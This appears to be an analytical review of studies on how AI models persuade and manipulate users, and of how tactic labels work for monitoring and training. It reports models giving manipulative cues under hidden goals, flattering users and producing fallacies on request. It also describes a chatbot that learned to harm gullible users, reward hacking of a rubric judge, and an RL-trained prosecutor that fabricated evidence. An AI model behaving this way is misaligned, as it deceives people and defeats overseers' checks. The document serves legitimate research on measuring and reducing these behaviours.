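With minimal instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one of the 40 persuasion techniques. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9% and framing in 34.3%. Rates varied widely by topic. Logical appeal appeared in 82.0% of replies to requests for explanations, 78.0% of those about marketing and 75.9% of those about politics. The figure for mental health would be about 40% if the four topics contributed equal numbers of replies. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of mental health replies, compared with 19.6% overall.

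The models also differed from one another. The table shows some of the techniques that four of them used more often than the average for all five.

| Model | Difference from average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Logical appeal +9.2, evidence-based persuasion +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | Framing +8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reciprocity +7.5, reflective thinking +6.9 |
| Qwen3 | Positive emotional appeal +11.1, affirmation +7.3, encouragement +5.4 |

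A user who asks Qwen3 about depression would therefore probably get more reassurance than one who asks Claude Sonnet 4. Poungpeth and colleagues take such differences as a sign that developers' training choices shape these habits. They worry that heavy encouragement could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help, though the audit did not test this.

For comparison, the researchers labelled 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same Reddit posts. Only 63.4% of these contained any technique. The next table compares the use of three techniques in the human comments and in model replies under the two sets of instructions. Some figures are calculated from the differences the study reports.

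| Technique | Reddit comments | Models, minimal instructions | Models told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 22.6% | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| Framing | 4.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% |
| Reflective thinking | 2.7% | 21.3% | 3.7% |

People relied more than the models did on negative emotion (by 10.3 percentage points) and on testimony from non-experts (by 7.8). The gap in testimony is unsurprising because Reddit users can draw on personal experiences that models don't have, such as getting divorced or taking antidepressants. Threats appeared only in the human comments.

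The comparison is imperfect because the commenters answered a full post, while the models answered a one-sentence version of it. Popular comments are also unrepresentative, since a joke or a blunt remark can attract more votes than a careful explanation. Longer texts have more room for techniques, so length may explain part of the gap.

### What a label on every reply measures

If nearly every reply contains a persuasion technique, an auditor can't tell a pushy reply from a patient one, or a model told to persuade from one given no such instruction, by checking whether a technique is present.

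The count is so high because the label set covers most of what helpful replies contain, as well as some of what manipulative ones do. On the forum for simple explanations, for example, a step-by-step answer to why the sky is blue counts as a logical appeal, although the user asked for an explanation. Encouraging a distressed person and asking someone to reflect on their options also count as techniques.

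The judge found no technique in more than a third of the Reddit comments, so it was not simply labelling everything. The audit therefore measured a real difference in style, with models explaining, structuring and encouraging more than popular Reddit commenters do. Calling all of this "spontaneous persuasion" makes it sound more troubling than the labels justify.

Nearly every reply contains some technique, so an auditor could learn more from the mix of techniques than from their presence. When the researchers told the models to persuade, reflective thinking, which invites the user to think the question over, fell from 21.3% of replies to 3.7%, while framing rose by 18.4 percentage points.

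### Why the two studies seem to disagree

GPT-4's tactics changed as the consultants pressed it, but Poungpeth and colleagues found much the same mix of techniques whatever the simulated user did. Logical appeal remained the most common technique, even when users corrected the model or argued with it, and the overall density of techniques hardly changed. Compliments did rise by 16.4 points after anecdotes, and evidence-based persuasion rose by 11.8 points after factual questions.

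This looks like evidence against escalation, but the audit was poorly placed to detect it:

- **The labels had a ceiling.** The judge named at most three techniques per reply, and a reply with twenty statistics could count the same as a reply with one.
- **The audit did not track the claim.** "You're right, because the later data changed" and "I stand by my answer, because the data support it" are both logical appeals, although only the second defends the original claim.
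- **The conversations were short.** If all 7,657 replies came from the 3,000 conversations with minimal instructions, the average was about 2.6 replies per conversation, which leaves little room for three steps of escalation.

If current models use persuasion techniques in almost every reply, GPT-4 may have been using them in the consultant study before anyone challenged it. The consultants' questions could then have increased its use of these techniques rather than prompted it to start using them.

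A better test would follow one claim through several rounds. One simulated user could ask about Somna and then object three times, while another asks the same question and then makes three neutral requests for more detail. At each turn, the auditor would record whether the model kept its claim, how much new data it added, how it treated the user and whether it answered any objection. If the tactics increased faster after objections than after neutral requests, the objections would be the likely cause.

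### Fallacies on request

In the consultant study and in half of Poungpeth and colleagues' conversations, nobody had asked the model to persuade. Kanke's DeflectBench tested whether models will produce bad arguments when a user asks for them, namely whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), personal attacks and red herrings. For the claim that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, a red herring might be to ask whether Qatar should have hosted the tournament.

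Kanke used 80 claims, of which 20 were true, 20 widely accepted, 20 contested and 20 false. Four models each answered 15 versions of the request for every claim, five times per version. All but ten of the 24,000 attempts produced a usable reply.

The judges classed a reply as labelled compliance if it supplied the fallacy and labelled it, for example with a notice that a whataboutism follows. They classed it as clean compliance if it supplied the fallacy with no label or disclaimer. Soft refusals include disclaimers and can overlap with labelled compliance, so the rows below can add up to more than 100%.

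| Model | Refused | Soft refusal | Labelled | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 24.6% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 1.7% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

GPT-5.5 gave users a ready-to-use fallacy in about one in seven replies, while Claude almost never did. The two models had similar refusal rates, so those rates alone don't show this difference.

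Kanke also reports that when Claude and GPT-5.5 complied, they substituted a different fallacy about half the time. This may be a misreading of the data. The fallacy matched the request in 52.7% of Claude's replies and 42.2% of GPT-5.5's. Across the four framings that named a fallacy, Claude replied without refusing an average of 52.6% of the time, and GPT-5.5 41.8%. These rates are so close to the match rates that most of the "mismatches" were probably refusals.

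### The framing of the request and the claim itself

The framing of the request strongly affected how often Claude and GPT-5.5 refused. DeepSeek and Grok refused at most 1.1% of requests under any framing, so the table omits them.

| Framing of the request | Claude refused | GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| For a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
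| With a stated wish to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| To teach students to recognise manipulation | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Free choice among the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Deflection, with no fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| The same, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

Some of this is sensible. Teachers need examples of fallacies, and at least 89% of each model's replies to the teaching request labeled the fallacy they contained.

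The results are harder to defend when Claude could choose which fallacy to use. It usually refused a plain request for a personal attack on a fictional opponent. When the request offered all three fallacies against the same opponent, Claude nearly always complied, and it chose personal attack most often. It added disclaimers to 75.5% of its free-choice replies, which would make them less useful.

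The models also disclosed less when the request didn't name the fallacy. GPT-5.5's rate of clean compliance was 9.1% when the request named a fallacy and 48.9% when it didn't, and Grok's rates were 64.4% and 98.7%. The labels in these models' replies may partly repeat the user's own words. A user who asks for help avoiding a question, without using the term "red herring", is less likely to get a warning along with the answer.

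The claim itself affected refusal much less. Averaged over all models and framings, refusal ranged from 19.3% for one claim to 30.3% for another, and Kanke concludes that refusal does not vary with the claim's content. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because two of the four models almost never refused, which shrinks any difference in the average. Claude refused to deflect from true claims 54.3% of the time and from contested ones 38.7% of the time. In eight replies, it refused on the grounds that the claim was true.

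The choice of claims also limits the finding. The claims cover the depth of Lake Baikal, the merits of rent control and the shape of the Earth, among other topics, but don't include an accusation by a victim of abuse or a warning about a dangerous product. Models might respond more to content when deflecting a claim could harm someone.

These rates measure how models respond when asked to deflect, not how often they deflect unprompted. Grok produced a fallacy in 99.9% of its replies, which shows that it follows such instructions, but not that it would change the subject when a user asked about the missing Somna trials. Claude's refusals don't guarantee that it would answer that question directly, either. To see how the two behaviours are related, an auditor could put the same 80 claims to the same models without asking for a deflection, and count the fallacies in the replies.

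### Which arguments models choose

Tactic counts record the type of argument a model uses but not its content. Two replies that both contain a logical appeal can give the same reason or completely different ones.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the content of essays by people and models. People wrote 1,039 essays for 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 for 61 *Boston Review* forums, each of which invited several writers to answer one question. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. A judge extracted each essay's main argument and compared it with others from the same debate. An argument counted as unique if no other essay in its group made substantially the same one.

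In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically argued that people should keep the habits that prevent disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about religious purification, how hygiene standards differ between cultures, or advertisers who profit from social anxiety.

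Part of that gap comes from the method, which makes people look more varied relative to models. Editors who commission several answers to one question have good reason to choose writers who will disagree. The researchers also reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which removed any unusual ones.

But the gap remained among essays that shared a main argument, where 41.0% of the humans' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Editors probably didn't cause much of that difference. The models tended to repeat general, hedged points, while people more often gave concrete ones specific to the topic. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays.

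Asking models for variety only partly helped. When prompted to vary their arguments as widely as possible, models produced arguments of which 45% to 82% were unique, depending on the model. Each model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made, because many of its new arguments matched nothing in the human essays. The lack of variety may also reinforce itself, since Kim, Chang and colleagues found that automated evaluators of human preference favoured both common arguments and model-written essays.

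A user who doubts one chatbot's answer about Somna may ask another and take the matching reply as confirmation, when both have only produced the same familiar argument. Auditors face a similar risk if they ask several models to list the considerations a balanced reply should include. Even when the researchers pooled the varied essays of all five models, they recovered only 67.8% of the arguments that only one person had made, compared with 98.1% of those that several people had made. An auditor who wants the less obvious objections on the list will need to ask people too.

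## Whether tactic counts predict influence on people

Tactic counts describe what a model writes. To find out whether the tactics influence anyone, researchers have to measure people's beliefs or actions before and after they talk to the model.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm occurs when a model tries to bypass someone's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting change in belief or behaviour is bad for the person.

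Suppose a chatbot warns two users that one more bad night without Somna could kill them. The first laughs and closes the window, and so suffers process harm but no outcome harm. The second believes the warning, buys Somna and cancels a doctor's appointment, and so suffers both. An audit of the chatbot's replies would give both conversations the same label, because only the users' reactions differed.

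Counting tactics is much cheaper than running experiments with people. If the counts reliably predicted outcomes, a developer could use them to estimate a model's influence before release. Akbulut and colleagues raise and test this possibility.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and ran experiments on three topics in each country. The experiments used fictional funds, supplements and campaign groups.

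| Subject | Question | First action offered | Action involving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy, such as live facial recognition by police | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to divide a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Invest a bonus in the chosen strategy |
| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer for sleep, digestion or inflammation | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

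The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
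- **Information cards:** Participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to the model.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. A belief counted as strengthened if the participant started at 50 or on the side being promoted and moved at least halfway from their starting point to the promoted end of the scale. It counted as flipped if they started on the other side and crossed 50.

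### The eight cues

The researchers looked for eight types of tactic, which they call manipulative cues. The examples here are invented.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | "One more bad night could give you a heart attack." |
| Appeal to guilt | "Your children deserve a parent who isn't exhausted." |
| Othering and maligning (disparaging or unfairly blaming a group) | "Only drug-company stooges criticise Somna." |
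| Doubt in one's environment (undermining trust in other people or institutions) | "You can't believe what doctors tell you about sleep." |
| Doubt in one's perception | "You only think you slept well last night." |
| False promises | "You will never have a bad night again." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone your age takes something like this." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "Order tonight, before it sells out." |

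A judge labelled every model reply in the conversations about public policy, the only subject on which the researchers had validated it. The judge was accurate on clear examples but much less accurate on borderline ones.

It found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where Gemini had a goal to pursue but no instructions to manipulate. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues.

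The rates were higher with simulated users, at 64.5% and 22.3%. When the model's only instruction was to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the higher rates to differences between simulated and real participants, so an audit that relies on simulated users may overstate how often a model manipulates real ones.

### Three times as many cues, similar results

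The next table compares the cue rates in the public policy experiments with what participants did. The outcome percentages are calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
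| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Both versions of the model outperformed the cards on every measure except donations, where the difference could be due to chance. Explicit steering produced cues at more than three times the rate of non-explicit steering, but their results did not differ significantly on any of the four measures.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict their success, but the data don't rule out an effect from the extra cues. For flipped beliefs, the true difference between the two kinds of steering could plausibly be from 3 percentage points in favour of non-explicit steering to 10 points in favour of explicit steering.

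Explicit steering also had the higher figure in all 12 comparisons across the three subjects, although only three of the differences were statistically significant:

- In finance, it strengthened 49% of beliefs, compared with 42% under non-explicit steering.
- In health, it strengthened 59%, compared with 50%.
- Also in health, it flipped 55%, compared with 41%.

The cues may not explain even these three differences. The researchers did not count cues in the finance and health conversations, and the instructions also changed other aspects of the model's responses. In the health experiments, participants rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable than the other version (3.3 against 2.8 out of 5) and more helpful (3.2 against 2.7). They may have followed its advice because it seemed better informed. Since the researchers assigned the instructions at random, the experiment can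 show the effect of the instructions as a whole, but not the effect of the cues alone.

A count would also be hard to convert into an amount of influence because the results varied by country. India differed significantly from the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take the actions they were offered.

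These outcomes are also only a stand-in for harm. A participant who moved money into the steady fund after the model recommended it counts as a success for the model, just like one who moved money into the risky fund. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm in order to measure it.

### Cue by cue

The researchers also correlated individual cues with outcomes, for cues with more than 150 observations. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position or act on it. Othering and doubt in one's environment were associated with more belief change.

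These correlations do not show that fear backfires or that maligning opponents works, because the researchers did not assign individual cues at random, and the model may have used them in response to the participant. The researchers also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the significant ones may be due to chance.

Such a correlation can be misleading. In an invented example, a chatbot tries to sell Somna to 100 resistant users and 100 receptive ones, and mostly uses fear on the resistant ones.

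| | Users | Bought Somna |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant, with fear | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Resistant, without fear | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Receptive, with fear | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Receptive, without fear | 80 | 48 (60%) |

In each group, an appeal to fear raises the share of users who buy Somna by ten percentage points. But overall, only 30% of users who received an appeal to fear bought it, compared with 50% of those who did not, so the appeals appear to discourage people from buying.

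The positive correlations could mislead in a similar way. The model might malign opponents more often on topics where people change their minds easily. A better test would randomly assign a single cue. For example, some participants would talk to a model that appeals to fear once and others to a model that never does, with everything else as similar as possible.

### Other detectors and belief change

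Several other detectors have predicted influence no better than Google DeepMind's eight cues, which suggests that its result isn't specific to those cues. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as loneliness and investing. In some conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, such as promoting paid products. The researchers scored the conversations with existing detection prompts and compared the scores with how much people's beliefs had changed.

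The presence of any unethical persuasion strategy had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the shift, and three other detectors of deception or manipulation had correlations between −0.02 and 0.04. Only a rating of overall persuasiveness was clearly related to the shift, with a correlation of 0.14, which would account for about 2% of the variation. Errors in the labels weaken correlations, but the labels would have to be nearly random to reduce a strong correlation to 0.02.

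Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final belief, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. However, the models also had the person's starting belief, which is informative by itself because someone who starts at 95 out of 100, for example, has little room to move up. The predictions also covered both the direction and size of the change, so the two sets of correlations are not directly comparable.

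Labels might still help the people who see them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 488 participants that tested an interface that names and explains manipulative tactics during a conversation. Participants who had the interface moved 78% less towards the model's harmful hidden goal. The interface also revealed the model's hidden incentives, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the tactic labels.

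### Flattery in spoken conversations

Frantzi and colleagues studied spoken conversations about feminism in which GPT-4o flattered almost every user. The 616 participants, all in the UK, rated their opinion from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Some spoke to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. GPT-4o either had no assigned stance or was told to maintain one of the two positions, but it was not told to persuade.

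| | No stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift compared with control group | −0.37 | −0.96 | +0.38 |
| Conversations with new evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Conversations that engaged with the user's stated reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |
| Conversations with sycophancy | 98% | 87% | 87% |

The researchers coded six techniques: validation, new evidence, leading questions, hedging, evasive changes of subject, and reframing the user's point. Validation and reframing appeared in at least 94% of conversations in every condition, so their presence could hardly explain why some conditions moved opinion further than others. Hedging appeared in 89% of the "too far" conversations and 56% to 66% of the others. Evasive changes of subject appeared in 55% of the "too far" conversations and 21% to 27% of the others.

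The condition with the most evidence also produced the largest shift in opinion. But the "too far" conversations contained evidence more often than the conversations with no stance, and moved opinion by about the same amount.

Participants were randomly assigned to conditions, which is good evidence that the conversations caused the differences in opinion. The techniques were not assigned, and Frantzi and colleagues treat the findings about them as descriptive. GPT-4o may have had better arguments for one side, which would lead it to present more evidence and also shift opinions more. It also treated users differently according to their views. When arguing that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 92% of users who agreed and only 25% of those who disagreed. The invented example about fear has the same problem.

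The study found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, but it can't rule out a modest effect. The estimated difference was −0.05 points on the opinion scale, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, which is more than the whole shift in two of the three conditions. About nine in ten conversations contained sycophancy, which left few without it for comparison. The study also found no clear sign that the effect of sycophancy depended on a user's initial opinion, as it might if flattery pushed people further in the direction they already leaned.

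Users rated sycophantic conversations as more persuasive. However, their persuasiveness ratings did not differ between the three conditions, even though their opinion shifts did. Asking users whether a model persuaded them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after the conversation.

### Facts change opinions most

Assigning tactics at random gives a stronger test. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each persuasive conversation used one of eight prompts:

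- **Information:** present many facts and much evidence.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views before arguing.
- **Storytelling:** use personal experiences and narratives.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the person's own values.
- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques from parliamentary debates.
- **Mega:** choose freely among all of these.
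- **Basic:** simply be as persuasive as possible.

The information prompt moved opinion the most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing moved it less than the basic prompt did.

The researchers also counted checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive (correlation 0.76), with an average gain of 0.3 percentage points for each extra claim. The correlation is quite uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts.

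Random assignment shows that the information prompt caused the extra persuasion. It is less clear that the number of facts was responsible, because the prompt could also have changed the length or tone of the replies.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, addressed that uncertainty by removing possible causes one at a time. In two experiments with 2,193 US adults, a model argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. The effect persisted when the researchers roughly halved the length of the replies, replaced the dialogue with one message, told participants that the model was trying to persuade them, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the model to inform rather than persuade.

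Of the changes tested, only telling the model to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning substantially weakened the effect. This is good causal evidence that the content of the argument mattered, but the instruction removed facts and reasoning together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Costello and colleagues also coded 16 strategies and found that larger changes in belief correlated with factual argument rather than with rapport or storytelling, which is consistent with the experiment.

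### The most influential tactic may look the most respectable

None of Google DeepMind's eight cues covers citing facts, and the SafePersuasion label set classifies evidence as rational persuasion. A monitor that counted only manipulative tactics could therefore flag nothing in responses to the prompt that changed opinions most in the 2025 experiments.

Sometimes that would be the right verdict. People should change their minds when they see good evidence, and the facts in the conspiracy study helped people give up poorly supported beliefs. But facts can also be presented selectively, as in the Somna reply.

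Arguments dense with factual claims can also be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings broadly matched those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts. The share of accurate claims was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with the others.

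The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% for the average conversation. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one. An auditor should therefore check the accuracy and completeness of evidence even in replies with no manipulative cues.

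### Changing a belief and prompting an action

Facts may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), newer models asked people in the UK to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with neutral conversations.

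In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned eight strategies. Information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine strategies raised it by 23.7 points, and one that had people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2.

In each experiment, a condition's effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signing (0.05 and 0.18). The experiments had only 15 and eight conditions, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. This could explain why the best tactics for changing attitudes differ from the best tactics for increasing signing. For example, a user who already believes in Somna doesn't need to hear about a fifth trial, but might respond to a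 suggestion to order it after dinner.

Facts were the most effective way to change attitudes, but all eight strategies increased signing, with only 7.5 points between the most and least effective. An auditor therefore needs to say which kind of influence a tactic count is supposed to predict.

### Do tactics reveal that a claim is false?

When an auditor can't check a claim, the tactics used to defend it may be a weak warning sign that it is false. Accuracy fell with the information prompt, but even in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, most claims made with that prompt were accurate, so an auditor who rejected them all would usually be wrong.

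Offering evidence is no better as a signal. GPT-4o offered new evidence in most of its conversations about feminism, whichever of two contradictory positions it was defending. In the conspiracy study, factual argument was mostly used to correct false beliefs.

The relationship between persuasion and accuracy also depends on how developers train a model. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models in the 2025 experiments, selecting replies that a second model predicted would be persuasive increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced accuracy by 2.2 points. Training on examples of successful conversations increased accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly changing persuasion.

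Inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no significant positive association with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

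These accuracy figures cover only the supporting statements. False statements can be used to support a true conclusion, and accurate statements can be used to support a false one, as with the four accurately described Somna trials. To test whether tactics reveal a false conclusion, researchers could label the tactics in debates like those of Carro and colleagues, in which copies of the same model defended true and false statements. If a detector could identify the false side from the tactics alone on new topics, the mix of tactics would be useful evidence about whether a conclusion is true.

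## Using tactic labels to monitor and train models

A developer may want a model's replies to contain fewer invented trials and frightening warnings, even if such tactics change few minds. Tactic labels could help developers compare models before release, flag single replies for review, warn users, and shape what a model learns in training. A detector accurate enough for one of these uses may not be accurate enough for another.

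### How much error each use can tolerate

**Comparing models** tolerates the most error, because an auditor can correct each model's count for the detector's mistakes. Large differences between models are also likely to remain even if many replies are mislabelled. In Kanke's test, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was judged to have supplied more unlabelled fallacies than Claude Opus 4.7, and the judges would have to be wrong about most of DeepSeek's replies for the reverse to be true.

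Smaller gaps between models need more care, because a detector may raise more false alarms on one model's writing than on another's. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models for articles free of propaganda. Their propaganda detector flagged none of GPT-4o's articles, 14.4% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral Small 3's. If those were false alarms, Mistral would look worse than GPT-4o even when neither had written any propaganda.

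An average can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to win the approval of simulated users. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible, and behaved well with the rest. An audit that used only typical simulated users would have missed this.

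**Flagging single replies** for a rare tactic requires a detector with a very low false-positive rate. If 1% of replies contain invented evidence and the detector catches 80% of those, its false-positive rate must be about 0.8% or lower for at least half its flags to be correct. Missed cases matter less, because reviewers can often find the cause of a fault from a few hundred real examples.

**Warning users** exposes them to every labelling mistake. At a 10% false-positive rate, someone who reads 20 sound replies a day would see two false warnings and probably soon ignore all warnings. Missed tactics also matter more here, since users may take the lack of a warning as approval. Careful wording can make errors less harmful. For example, "This reply does not name the specialists" is useful even if the specialists exist, unlike "This is a fallacy". Walsh recommends teaching employees to recognise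 persuasion tactics, but reports no test of whether that helps.

**Training** requires the most accurate labels, because the model can learn which labeling mistakes earn a reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions while GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts gave credit that a panel of three stronger judges would have withheld. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. When a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, replaced GPT-4o-mini, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

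An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low. The relevant error rate is the judge's rate on the replies the model will learn to write, which nobody can measure in advance.

### Training a prosecutor to win convictions

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, from Microsoft Research and Princeton, is the most direct test of tactic labels in training. The study uses records of 1,221 trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model plays the prosecutor and argues for conviction over three rounds, using a fixed list of evidence. A second model plays the juror and estimates the probability of guilt after each round. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

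The label set adapts the 40 techniques that Zeng and colleagues collected. Splitting "exploiting weakness" into three narrower strategies brings the total to 42, of which the researchers class 11 as misaligned:

- **Distortive:** false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours.
- **Coercive:** threats, social punishment, creating dependency, discouragement, belief coercion (telling the juror what to conclude), authority impersonation (giving orders as if from an official) and procedural manipulation (misstating rules such as the burden of proof).

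The other 31 count as aligned, including appeals to guilt and fear, which Google DeepMind's researchers classed as manipulative cues. No label covers selective evidence.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. At first, the score depended almost entirely on the juror:

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

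The format score rewards answers that follow the required layout. Over 100 training steps, the average rise in a stubborn juror's belief increased from 0.49 to 0.86 for the model Qwen3-4B and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger Qwen3-8B. The highest possible rise was 0.90.

The number of different misaligned strategies per trial increased by more than 25%, and the number of fabricated claims more than quadrupled. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor presented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, although the records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed. The prosecutor fabricated claims in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with the neutral one. Fabrication also increased in two settings outside the training, a house sale and a nutrition consultation.

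The set-up made lying unusually effective. The juror was told that the prosecutor might hold some evidence back, but that any evidence it revealed was true. The juror therefore had no reason to doubt a surprise confession, whereas a human juror might doubt one. The experiment shows what a model can learn when fabrication works and carries no penalty, but not how well fabrication works on people.

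The researchers analysed 8,800 sets of arguments to see which strategies the reward favoured, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief, as were logical appeal and anchoring. Honest methods could also earn a high reward, but the formula did not favour them over dishonest ones.

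### Adding a penalty for misaligned strategies

The researchers first told the prosecutor which strategies to avoid. Before reinforcement learning, these instructions reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. Training the models on examples of clean arguments reduced them further, by up to 45.1%. But both models soon returned to the forbidden strategies once reinforcement learning rewarded only the juror's belief. In one trial, Qwen3-4B listed "No false claims or misrepresentation" among its rules in its written reasoning, then relied on an invented letter in its argument.

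The researchers then changed the reward:

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies

Suppose a prosecutor raises a juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.9 using false information, misrepresentation and belief coercion. Leaving out the format score, the reward is the 0.8 gain in belief minus a 0.9 penalty for the three tactics, or −0.1. An honest argument that raises belief only to 0.5 earns 0.4.

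The next table compares the results. The penalised models trained for 200 steps, and one version had first learned from clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini.

| Training | Model | Change in misaligned strategies per trial | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief only | Qwen3-4B | More than +25% | +76% |
| Belief only | Qwen3-8B | More than +25% | +132% |
| Penalty | Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
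| Penalty | Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty after clean examples | Qwen3-4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Penalty after clean examples | Qwen3-8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The belief-only runs used a prompt without the strategy definitions, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the penalty clearly reduced use of the labelled strategies, though it also reduced persuasion somewhat. The version with clean examples had a balance of persuasion and strategy use similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

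Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies. A prosecutor can stop telling the juror what to conclude without weakening the case, but dropping an invented confession leaves a gap in the evidence. The formula may also be partly responsible, because it counts each strategy once per trial, so six fabricated claims receive the same 0.3 penalty as one.

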